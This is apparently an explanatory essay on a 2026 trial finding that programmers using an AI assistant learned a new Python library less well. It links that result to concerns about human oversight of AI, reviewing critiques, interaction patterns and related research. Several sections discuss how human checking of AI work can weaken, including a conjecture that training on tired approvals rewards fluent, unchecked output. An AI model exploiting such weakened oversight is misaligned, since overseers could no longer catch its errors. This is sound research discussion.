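# Judy Hanwen Shen on AI assistance, skill formation and human oversight of AI

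## The argument: checking AI work takes skills that AI use may keep people from learning

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system does, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. To do this, they must be able to tell when the system has gone wrong. In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked whether working with AI keeps people from developing that ability. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports their randomized trial, in which 52 programmers had to use a software library new to them. Those who had an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards. This result led Shen and Tamkin to worry about who will be able to supervise AI systems as those systems take over more of the work, but most of their broader argument rests on things the trial did not test.

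Judy Hanwen Shen is a computer scientist who did the study in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research program at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Alex Tamkin is a researcher at the company. Anthropic's blog post *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) accompanied the paper. The company filed it under "Alignment", its heading for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The post lists Shen and Tamkin as the project's leaders but credits three other people with editorial support, so its wording is not entirely theirs, though the news site The Decoder quoted a sentence from it as if it were. Shen seems to have published nothing on the subject alone, so her views can only be inferred from work she wrote with others.

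### What the two had worked on before

Some of that work concerns overreliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) measured it as the share of a model's wrong answers that a person accepts. The study gave 178 online participants the same 20 hotel reviews and asked which were genuine and which came from people who had never stayed at the hotel. Everyone saw an AI model's verdicts, 8 of which were wrong. Some participants also saw the words in each review that supported the verdict, and others saw those words plus a second model's opposite verdict and its supporting words. People who saw both models' verdicts accepted fewer of the first model's wrong verdicts than people who saw only its explanation, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. The extra reading does not explain the difference, because another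 group saw evidence for both sides from one model and accepted more of its errors than the group that saw two models disagree.

That remedy changes what checkers see when they decide, but has little to do with what they know. Reingold and colleagues deliberately chose a task that needs no expertise and on which unaided people do not do much better than guessing (62% at most in an earlier study). Code is different, because a reviewer who does not understand it can learn little from two models disagreeing about it.

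In *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Tamkin described a direction that his team had not actively worked on. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might become so numerous and fast that people lose track of them, and he thought this could cause problems even if no single agent was malicious or smarter than a human expert. He wanted to know when people hand control to such systems and how easily they could take it back. One thing he suggested measuring was skill decay, such as whether someone who uses an AI coding assistant gets worse at coding over time. The trial he ran with Shen measured something close to skill decay, but not skill decay itself.

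### The premises

Shen and Tamkin do not number the steps of their argument. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation moves workers from doing a task to supervising it.
2. Supervisors answer for the result, so they must be able to find errors and fix them.
3. Novices acquire that ability by doing the work themselves.
4. AI assistance lets novices finish the work without learning what it would have taught them.
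5. So human oversight gets weaker as AI does more of the work.

The trial gives evidence about premise 4 only. The authors hypothesised that a programmer who has AI generate the code is taking "a shortcut to task completion without a pronounced learning stage", and they compared people who could take the shortcut with people who could not. They assume the other premises, with varying support. They cite labour economics for the move from doing work to supervising it, and give the examples of factory robots, which left people to supervise the machines, and accounting software, which left people to look for better tax strategies. They support the need to find errors by pointing to liability and to high-stakes software, which people may debug and test before release. The idea that novices learn by doing comes from theories of experiential learning, which link real tasks to learning new concepts.

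No participant had to supervise an AI system, and the researchers did not follow anyone into later work. Their conclusion is therefore an inference, and they word it cautiously, writing that people "may not possess the necessary skills to validate and debug AI-written code". It also depends on an unstated assumption that people don't later learn what they missed. A programmer who lets the assistant write the code today might read the documentation next month, when the code breaks. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that the study does not settle whether a quiz taken straight after a task predicts longer-term skill.

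In most of the productivity studies that Shen and Tamkin review, less experienced workers benefit most from AI tools. Peng and colleagues, for example, found that developers using the coding assistant Copilot finished a task 55.5% faster, and that novices gained more than others. This makes the worry a practical one, because less experienced workers ought to be learning fastest and also have the strongest reason to let the assistant do the work.

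### What a checker has to know

To run the trial, the authors had to decide which skills people will need to supervise AI-written code. From a review of computer science assessments, they took four abilities that teachers usually test: debugging, code reading, code writing and conceptual understanding. Their quiz covered all of these except code writing.

Debugging skills let a person notice that AI-written code is wrong and work out why it fails. Being able to read code lets them verify what it does before anyone relies on it. They need conceptual understanding to judge whether the code uses a library as its designers intended, because code can misuse a library and still run. Shen and Tamkin consider remembering a function's exact syntax less important, because people can easily correct a mistake by searching the web or asking an AI system.

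Trio, the Python library in the trial, runs several operations concurrently. Anyone can look up the name of its function for pausing a program, but a call to that function needs the keyword "await" in front of it. Without the keyword, Python creates the operation but never runs it, and issues only a warning. A reviewer who does not know what awaiting does may not notice that the keyword is missing.

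The choice of abilities is sensible, but it is the authors' judgement. They did not watch people review AI-written code to see which abilities helped them catch errors. Writing code may still be worth a learner's time. If novices do learn by doing the work, writing code may be how they gain the other three abilities, even if nobody ends up needing the skill itself.

### Losing a skill and never having it

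Everyone in the trial was new to Trio, so the AI group learned less about it rather than losing knowledge they already had. The two are easily confused. Tamkin's talk was about skills decaying, Shen and Tamkin write once of an "erosion" of understanding, and commentators often call both "deskilling", which properly means losing a skill through lack of practice.

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cite the trial as evidence about skill formation and say that it does not estimate long-term deterioration. For evidence of deterioration, they cite a study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI-assisted detection, the rate at which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so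 changes in effort or in the mix of patients may account for some of the drop.

Doctors who have lost a skill can compare their results with their earlier, better ones, and practice may bring the skill back. Programmers who never learned a skill have no earlier results to compare with, so they may not notice that they lack it. Their employer may not notice either, as long as older colleagues who learned without AI still catch the mistakes.

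### Where the argument comes from

Lisanne Bainbridge described a general form of this worry in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. This happens because automation takes away the ordinary work that kept them in practice.

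Shen and Tamkin, who do not cite Bainbridge, connect their work to AI safety through scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge. Citing a 2022 paper on the problem by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, they write that supervising increasingly capable systems becomes harder if people are worse at understanding code. Bowman and colleagues studied how AI assistance can help people evaluate difficult tasks and, as Gan and Gan observe, took those people's own ability as given. In the skill-formation argument, AI use can change that ability, so the gap between systems and their supervisors could widen both because systems become more capable and because people learn less. In his talk, Tamkin extended the problem to organisations of many agents, where a person could understand each agent individually.

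Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, think that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent must approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and meanwhile they get less practice at the underlying task. If developers then train their systems on those approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads fluently, training may favour output that people approve without checking. This last step is a conjecture, and the position paper it appears in reports no experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that users may never develop the basic skills of a task they give to agents. The trial studied nearly the same problem, but they do not cite it.

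Gan and Gan add an economic mechanism. They ask how much human skill an organisation would choose to maintain if it had an automated checker that worked well. In their model the probability of missing an error is

$$m = \Phi\left(a - b\sqrt{I_0 + NK + G}\right)$$

Here $K$ is human skill, $N$ the number of inspection steps in which people apply it, and $G$ the precision of the automated checker. $I_0$ stands for whatever evidence is available without either, $b$ for the size of the error, and $a$ for a threshold that depends on how many false alarms the organisation will put up with. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Skill and checker sit under the same square root, so one can stand in for the other. As $G$ rises, another unit of $K$ prevents fewer misses and the organisation has less reason to pay for it. (This holds for any checker if the tolerated false-alarm rate is above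 about 2.3 percent; below that, it can fail when the checker is weak.)

In their simulation, replacing the weakest checker with the strongest raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works. But the organisation with the strong checker keeps up no routine practice, so when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0 percent at the organisation with the weak checker. After ten periods of rebuilding, the gap is still 6 percentage points. These figures depend on parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it is cheaper, so the result does not depend on anyone being lazy or fooled.

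### Could machines do the checking?

Shen and Tamkin argue that human testing makes software safer only if the engineers who do it can follow the code and find its errors. Even if they are right, the testing may not have to be done by humans. Automated tests run whether or not anyone understands the code. A second AI system can review the work of the first. For some programs, a proof checker can confirm that the code meets a formal specification. If these methods work well enough, supervisors no longer need to find errors themselves, and the loss of debugging skills among programmers is no more worrying than the loss of long division.

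Reingold and colleagues, writing for another purpose, distinguish answers whose explanation proves them, such as a path through a maze or a worked solution to a maths problem, from answers whose explanation only supports them, such as the highlighted words in a hotel review. A program with a machine-checked proof is an answer of the first kind, so the reader's expertise matters much less. But the proof only shows that the program meets its specification. Whether the specification is right remains open to argument, and somebody has to know the field well enough to judge.

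Tests have a similar limit, since they cover only the cases that a person or system thought of. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A second AI reviewer is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the other people and models involved. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second model relying on the same incorrect reference material.

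Mitchell and colleagues welcome automated checks on properties that need no judgement, but argue that better tools alone won't remove the need for human skill, because explanations and logs need a reader with the capacities that AI use wears down. This is a fair answer to people who rely on explanations, but a weaker one to people who rely on proof checkers, which need no attentive reader. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the claim that well-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, because it assumes advances nobody has demonstrated and because regulations require oversight now. The point about regulation shows that someone will have to oversee AI, but not that their oversight will be useful.

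Gan and Gan concede more, accepting that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if a second means of checking still works, or if it can safely delay a decision or suspend the service. If none of these options is available, retraining people after the checker fails comes too late. For example, if people lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation must start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs to avoid falling short before the training helps.

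So the objection applies to only some of the skills a supervisor would need. It seems to apply most to debugging, which is a problem for the argument because debugging is where the two groups in the trial differed most. It seems to apply less to conceptual understanding, since people need that to say what a program should do.

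## The controlled experiment: what was measured and what it says about oversight

Shen and Tamkin used sessions of about an hour per person to test their premise that AI lets people finish unfamiliar work without learning from it.

### Recruitment and tasks

Shen and Tamkin recruited participants through a crowd-work platform, where people do small paid jobs online, and paid each a flat 150 US dollars. To qualify, people had to say that they had more than a year's experience with Python, wrote it at least weekly, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio. Of the 58 people who received the study, 53 finished it. Shen and Tamkin disqualified one of them for leaving four quiz questions blank, under rules they had registered before the study began, which left 26 people in each group.

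Everyone started with a short Python exercise, without AI, that was unrelated to Trio. They then had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Each task came with starter code and a brief explanation of the concepts, as in a tutorial. Both groups could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution to either task on request.

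The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and, according to Anthropic, also told them that a quiz would follow. Both the instructions and an on-screen reminder encouraged the AI group to use the assistant. The results therefore describe people who are working in a hurry and have been encouraged to use an AI assistant.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. Some questions were conceptual, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task raises an unhandled error. Others involved reading code or finding bugs. In one, the code incorrectly opened a "nursery", Trio's container for concurrent tasks.

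### Four pilots

The first two pilots, with 39 and 107 people, failed because participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the first, 35% of them did so. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25% in the second, where people also used AI for the quiz. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform, where screen recordings let them confirm that the no-AI group followed the rules. Leaving AI users in that group would probably have made the gap between the groups look smaller.

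In the third pilot, which had 20 participants, people scrolled back and forth through the quiz and worked out some answers from code in other questions, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because with five, AI users could get through more tasks in the time than those without AI and so see more of the concepts on the quiz.

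The fourth pilot, pilot D, also had 20 people. Only 60% of the control group finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of the AI group. The recordings showed people stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as exception handling and string formatting, so Shen and Tamkin added hints on both for the main study. The gap in quiz scores between the groups was very large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of individual scores) of 1.7. Shen and Tamkin suspected that so small a pilot exaggerated the effect, so they planned the main study around an effect half that size, 0.85, but the main study found an even smaller one.

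### Results

In the main study the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average than the control group. Cohen's d was 0.738 and the p-value 0.010, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in a hundred if the assistant made no difference. The two figures fit together. With 26 people per group,

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2} = 0.738 \times \sqrt{13} \approx 2.66$$

which does correspond to a p-value of about 0.010. They also imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, and that the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 1 to 7 points. This is decent evidence that the assistant lowered scores, and poor evidence of how much. The groups also overlapped a lot. If scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the AI group would still beat a random member of the control group about three times in ten.

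The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The averages probably understate the time saved, because four people in the control group had not finished the second task when the 35 minutes ran out, while everyone in the AI group had. About half the AI group also retyped some or all of the assistant's code by hand. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke calculates that the rest of the AI group was about 25% faster than the control group. His figure isn't reliable either, because leaving people out after the fact breaks the randomization. Still, the trial gives little reason to think that AI saves no time on such work.

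The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. This pattern would matter a good deal for oversight if it held up, but it needs further testing because Shen and Tamkin did not preregister the breakdown and asked few questions of each type. Their explanation is that the control group got more practice fixing errors. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and ten of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error had the assistant. The control group also ran into more errors specific to Trio, such as calling a function without awaiting it, and the quiz covered these. The explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because the assistant changed several things at once, including how much code people wrote themselves.

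### Who the participants were

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but according to the paper's table, more than half of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four had three years' experience or less. They may still have had junior jobs, but the paper's background data do not include seniority at work. All were new to Trio, though most had used asyncio, Python's standard library for the same kind of work (18 in the AI group and 20 in the control group).

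This limits what the trial can show about beginners, the main concern of the oversight argument. In *Opinionated Read*, a blog post on the paper, Graham Lee interprets the paper's chart of results by experience to mean that less experienced programmers got much faster with AI without learning less. But that comparison includes only two people with the assistant and two without.

Prior knowledge also affects how to read the scores. One of the sample quiz questions is about what happens when "await" appears in an asynchronous function, which an asyncio user would probably know already. With groups of 26, random assignment should balance prior knowledge only roughly. Before the study, six people in the control group and three in the AI group got every question right on a five-question test of asynchronous programming. This small difference might account for a little of the gap in quiz scores.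 Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how long people took on the warm-up exercise, which barely changed the effect (d = 0.725), but they report no adjustment for scores on the earlier test.

### Where the "17%" comes from

The paper and the blog post both give the headline result as 17%, and the press repeated it. The Decoder, for example, wrote that AI users scored "17 percent worse" and printed a chart with averages of around 50% and 65%. The published figures do not agree with one another:

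| Figures | Control group | AI group | Gap in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of Anthropic's post | 67% | 50% | 17 | 25% |
| Figure description in the post | about 65% | about 50% | about 15 | about 23% |
| Paper, 4.15 of 27 points | – | – | 15.4 | – |

The 17 matches the difference between 67 and 50, so it is in percentage points. A drop from 67 to 50 is about a quarter, so a reader who takes "17% lower" literally will underestimate the loss. Rounding doesn't explain why the post's text and the paper differ, because averages that round to 67 and 50 must be at least 16 percentage points apart. The chart's averages fit the 4.15 points better.

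Shen and Tamkin posted a second version of the paper on 1 February 2026. In their note on it, they list only typo fixes in the table of participants' backgrounds and a corrected link to the registered plan, with no change to the headline result. "About 15 percentage points" is the safest way to state that result. The paper's "two grade points" also overstates it if a letter grade covers ten percentage points. None of this affects the effect size or the p-value.

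### Was the comparison fair?

A programmer argues in the blog review *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* that the trial compared tools with no tools. The control group worked on a coding interview website that apparently lacked code completion and other common features, while the AI group could get the same help from the assistant. The programmer adds that the time limit put more stress on the control group, and concludes that the trial cannot show whether AI impairs learning.

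She is right that the assistant supplied syntax as well as solutions, and that the trial can't separate their effects. It is also hard to know what else participants had to work with. Lee complains that the paper doesn't name the platform or describe its features, and that it prints only samples of the quiz. The paper does say that participants could run their code as often as they liked.

Her objection is weakened by the fact that the control group did better, since worse tools and more stress should have lowered its scores. In pilot D, before the researchers added the syntax hints, the control group was even more hampered and its lead on the quiz was larger, though with 20 people that comparison is weak. It is also not clear that the control group felt more stress. The comments she quotes are about the screen recording and the quiz, which both groups faced, and both groups said they enjoyed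 the task.

The objection holds only if the lack of tools helped people learn by making them look up and fix things that a normal editor would have handled. That is possible, and it would mean that code completion also reduces learning, though less than a chat assistant does. Shen and Tamkin also acknowledge that they did not compare AI with help from a person. A colleague who hands over finished code may teach no more than the assistant did.

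Time pressure seems a better objection, but it applies mainly to the AI group, who could skip concepts that the other participants had to work through however rushed they felt. One participant in the AI group wrote that the time limit had changed how much effort went into "building mental models", and that they had wanted to understand Trio better than they allowed themselves to. Participants in both groups also had little incentive to learn Trio, since they earned the same whatever they learned and might never use it again, a problem that Goedecke points out and the paper lists among its limitations. With more time, or a job that depended on Trio, the gap might well have been smaller. But programmers often work to deadlines, and Shen and Tamkin expect such pressure to push junior developers towards the same shortcuts.

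### Does the quiz measure skill?

The quiz left out code writing, but including it would more likely have widened the gap between the groups than narrowed it. Engineer's Codex's *The truth about AI and skill retention* argues that the omission favoured the control group, because AI helps most with writing code. But nobody was allowed to use AI during the quiz, so the questions would have tested whether people could write Trio code unaided, which the control group had just spent longer practising.

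The newsletter also objects that half an hour with a tutorial, followed by a test on it, is not what most people mean by forming a skill. This objection is harder to answer, and Shen and Tamkin accept it, writing that skill formation ideally takes months or years. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, uses a stricter standard from learning science, under which learning must last over time and carry over to new conditions. The quiz tested neither, because it came straight after the tasks and covered the concepts people had just used. The control group might have forgotten its extra knowledge within a week, or the AI group might have caught up the first time it needed Trio.

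Other researchers have added a delayed test. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI assistance with 26 who did not. The AI users got higher marks for their code, 0.89 against 0.69, but did worse on a quiz right afterwards, 0.41 against 0.53. The quiz gap was unchanged after 48 hours. Twelve of the AI users could not recall any line of the code, compared with one student in the other group.

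Fan also summarises two experiments with longer delays. Barcaui found that people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied traditionally. Contractor and Reyes instead found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and that most of the gain remained after a week. There therefore seems to be less reason than in January 2026 to worry that an immediate quiz picks up a difference that soon vanishes. Whether AI access helps or harms learning seems to depend on the setting, and one trial with one library can't settle that question.

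### From quiz scores to catching an AI's mistakes

Even if the quiz measures a skill, it is only an indirect measure of oversight, because Shen and Tamkin never asked anyone to review AI-written code. They also didn't test whether people would accept wrong code, whereas Reingold, Shen and Talati had tested whether people would accept wrong verdicts on hotel reviews. Such a test would have been hard to run with these tasks, since the assistant could solve both correctly and most of the AI group's programs worked on the first run.

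The debugging questions come closest to a supervisor's work. But people answering them know that there is a bug, while a supervisor reading a few hundred lines of plausible code has to suspect one first, which may be the harder part. A supervisor also has help that the quiz did not provide, such as tests to run and a second AI system to consult. One control participant thought they would have done much better if they could have referred to their own earlier code, and a real reviewer would normally have the code available. The quiz could therefore overstate or understate the damage to oversight.

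At the time of the experiment, the AI group would probably have been worse at checking Trio code by reading it. Someone who does not know how errors pass from one Trio task to another would have trouble spotting code that handles them wrongly. Showing that such people will be worse at supervising AI in their jobs would require a different kind of evidence.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a setup that could provide some of it. Its platform plants small, realistic bugs in the AI-generated code that programming students receive and gives feedback like what developers get at work. The students must find and fix the bugs themselves. The platform is meant to teach code review. The study compares the planted bugs with ones the AI made by itself, but it does not compare students who learned with AI to students who learned without it.

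Combining the two designs would give a direct test. Researchers could teach two groups Trio as Shen and Tamkin did, wait a few weeks, then give everyone the same AI-written program with errors in it and count how many each group caught. A missing "await" would be a good error to plant because it triggers only a warning. The count would show whether people who had learned with the assistant knew what the warning meant or ignored it.

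## What the screen recordings showed, and the advice drawn from them

Everyone in the AI group had the same assistant, but some learned about as much as people who worked without it. To see what these learners had done differently from the rest of their group, Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings, which 51 of the 52 participants had uploaded. They noted when each person began a task, typed to the assistant, received an answer, searched the web, pasted or retyped the assistant's code, or ran into an error. They published the annotated transcripts.

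They also labelled what people typed to the assistant. Explanations were the most common request (79 queries), followed by code (51) and debugging help (9). A few people asked what the assistant could do, or thanked it. Of the 25 people in the AI group with recordings, 21 asked for at least one explanation and 16 asked for code. Four asked only for code.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin then sorted 24 people into six interaction patterns based on the type and number of their queries, the number of queries per task, and the time they spent actively coding.

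| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked one or two questions, then gradually handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
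| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the three high-scoring patterns average

$$\frac{2 \times 86 + 3 \times 68 + 7 \times 65}{12} \approx 69\%,$$

which is roughly the control group's level. The three low-scoring patterns average about 33%. The people who learned more did not take longer overall, at about 23 minutes against 24, although delegation was the quickest pattern of all.

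Delegation and generation-then-comprehension looked nearly the same on screen until participants in the latter group asked follow-up questions. By the second task, the assistant was writing the progressive group's code, and the group did badly largely because they had not mastered that task's concepts.

### Would copying a high-scoring pattern help?

The trial can't show that any of the patterns preserved learning, because participants chose their own. Someone who already knew asyncio might only need to ask how Trio differs from it, and one participant did ask the assistant about parallels between the two. That person might have done well on the quiz with any pattern, or with no assistant. Fan makes the same point about stronger or more motivated learners. Shen and Tamkin write in their abstract that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes", which sounds like a causal claim. Anthropic's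 post says that the analysis "does not draw a causal link" between patterns and learning, but the paper doesn't include this caveat.

Within each group, people who spent longer actively coding scored lower on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that experienced programmers need less time and know more to begin with. Prior knowledge could also explain the patterns.

The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the programmer who objected to the control group's tools suggests that these two may have outscored the three who asked for code and explanation together because a learner has something specific to ask about once the code exists. That is a reasonable guess, but she warns that with so few people the differences may be statistical artefacts.

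The very clean split is a further reason for caution. The trial's results imply that quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across both groups, though the AI group's own spread may have been somewhat wider. If scores follow a bell curve with a 21-point standard deviation, the top half of a group will average about 33 points more than the bottom half. The high and low patterns are about 37 points apart, so sorting people by how they used the assistant separated them about as well as sorting them by score would have. The way people used the assistant may have predicted their scores that closely, or knowing the scores may have influenced where the researchers drew the lines. They do not list quiz scores among the features they used for sorting, but they do not say whether they had seen the scores by then.

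Other researchers have found similar differences, often with the same weakness. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and gave some of them access to AI. Students who had the AI draft their essays handed in better ones, but their advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without it. Students who used it mainly for explanations still had higher test scores than the control group. These students also chose how to use the AI, and only 9% of the AI users, fewer than ten people, had it draft their essays.

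In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two AI tools. One was a coding agent that edited their files. The other was a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so its users had to write the code themselves. The agent users understood their own finished code much less well (Cohen's d above 0.8). This is better evidence than the recordings that attempting the work helps. But understanding one's own code is different from learning a new skill, and the agent users were no worse at extending their code afterwards, apparently because they had better code to start from.

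### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's better scores to practice at resolving errors unaided, but not every error would teach much. The most common ones were misspelt names, which people quickly corrected. Two others were specific to how Trio works. One was the warning about a missing "await", and the other was an error that appears when someone gives Trio the result of calling an asynchronous function instead of the function itself. To fix either one, a programmer has to understand that calling an asynchronous function does not by itself run it, which someone who pastes in working code never has to work out.

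The programmer who reviewed the paper doubts this account because the iterative debugging group had the lowest scores, even though they spent the longest on the tasks and, she says, ran into the most errors. She is right about the time, but her claim about errors is harder to check because Shen and Tamkin do not report errors by pattern.

Her objection counts against the idea that more errors mean more learning, but less against what Shen and Tamkin propose, since the iterative debuggers had the assistant resolve their errors. The conceptual inquiry group also ran into many errors but resolved them without the assistant, and scored 65% to the debuggers' 24%. Cause and effect could still run the other way, because people who did not understand Trio would have had more errors they could not fix and more reason to ask for help. The label "iterative debugging" is also a loose fit, since the group's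 four members made at least 20 queries in total, while Shen and Tamkin labelled only nine queries in the whole study as debugging.

The five people who got code from the assistant and asked about it are a bigger problem for the error explanation. They averaged 75%, above the control group, though they probably had fewer errors to fix. They seem to have learned from explanations some of what others learned from errors, at least for this quiz. Knowing whether they also learned to debug would be most useful for oversight, but Shen and Tamkin do not break down each pattern's scores by type of question.

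### Retyping and pasting

Nine people in the AI group pasted the assistant's code, nine retyped it by hand, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. So 22 people used its code, although only 16 had asked for any. The assistant presumably included code in its answers to other questions.

The people who pasted the AI's code were fastest. Those who retyped it took about as long as the control group and scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted. Shen and Tamkin infer that mental effort may matter more than time spent. Retyping code may make people look at every line, but it doesn't require them to decide anything.

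Goedecke excludes the retypers to dispute the finding that AI did not speed people up. His 25% figure is unreliable, but he has a point that the average time partly reflects the odd habit of retyping. He also notes that the people who wrote their own code with some help from the assistant worked fast and scored perhaps a point below the control group. There were only four of them, but this would be an attractive way to work if the result held up in a larger sample.

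### Advice for learners, managers and tool makers

In the paper, Shen and Tamkin advise workers who are learning something new to be "mindful of their reliance on AI", and argue that effort is worthwhile even when it means running into errors. More specific habits, such as asking for explanations, following up on generated code and attempting the work oneself, come from the high-scoring patterns that both the paper and the post describe. Only the post says that "getting painfully stuck" is likely to be important for mastery.

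The trial did not test the effect of being stuck, which probably isn't always useful. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. The odds that students would revise their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to do as when it only prompted them to reflect. More revision doesn't necessarily mean more learning, but a novice who doesn't know what to try next may give up.

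The advice to managers, which appears only in Anthropic's post, is to think about how they deploy AI tools and to choose systems or designs that let engineers keep learning as they work, so that they can oversee what they build. The post does not suggest any particular measure. The paper contains only a more general recommendation to adopt AI carefully, particularly where safety is critical. Managers might find this hard because delegation was the fastest pattern in the recordings, so judging engineers by speed would favour people who scored 39% on the quiz.

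Both texts point to learning modes, settings that make an AI product teach as well as answer, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Explanatory and Learning modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Explanatory style adds "Insight" blocks, each with two or three points about the code. The Learning style adds these too, and also leaves some of the code to the user. Claude writes the routine parts, and where there is a design decision, such as how to handle errors, it leaves a few lines blank and explains what is needed. The Learning style resembles the hybrid pattern with some coding added, except that the explanations come whether or not the user asks for them. The assistant in the trial had no such mode, so the recommendation rests on the modes' resemblance to the hybrid pattern.

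### Does such advice work?

Researchers can assign people a tool more easily than a habit. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. So a design that withholds answers may prevent the harm, though students who used it in this trial did no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

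Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning, a learning mode already on the market, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used the mode in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, and their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than those of the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). The other classes had ordinary lessons rather than an ordinary chatbot, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the learning mode itself. Teachers also planned and led the sessions, and a programmer working alone would not have that support. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, which is discouraging if the aim is to protect beginners.

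The closest test of the advice to learners is *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), which left the answers available and tried to change what people asked for. In the study, 704 adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI too. The other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only if explicitly asked. Two of these four groups also got metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about their own thinking. After each problem, it described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for in their own understanding. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Two of the four groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more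 help: 10 with guidance or no help, 5 with an intermediate result and 1 with the full answer.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half (1.51). People with the assistant alone got 62% of the test questions right, and people who also had feedback, but no change to their points, got 67%, a difference of about a third of a question. The evidence is not strong, since Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, as they had planned, and both results would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. People with feedback were as likely as others to ask for at least one full answer, but less likely to do it again on the next problem (56%, against 70% without feedback).

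The group without AI got 65%, so feedback brought people to about the level they might have reached by practising alone. The assistant by itself did no significant harm either. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask for the full answer put people off. Fewer than 40% of those with the assistant alone ever asked for it, whereas 16 of the 25 recorded AI users in the Trio trial asked for code. If they are right, a small change to a tool's default behaviour might reduce the self-control that the advice requires of learners. However, the test came straight after practice, so it has the same weakness as the Trio quiz.

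The points had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. They mainly made people use the assistant less, including, it seems, for the kind of guidance that might have helped them. The points were worth no money, so a real incentive might work differently. Still, managers have some reason to doubt that discouraging AI use in general will make their engineers learn more.

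## Reception and later studies: how far the findings extend

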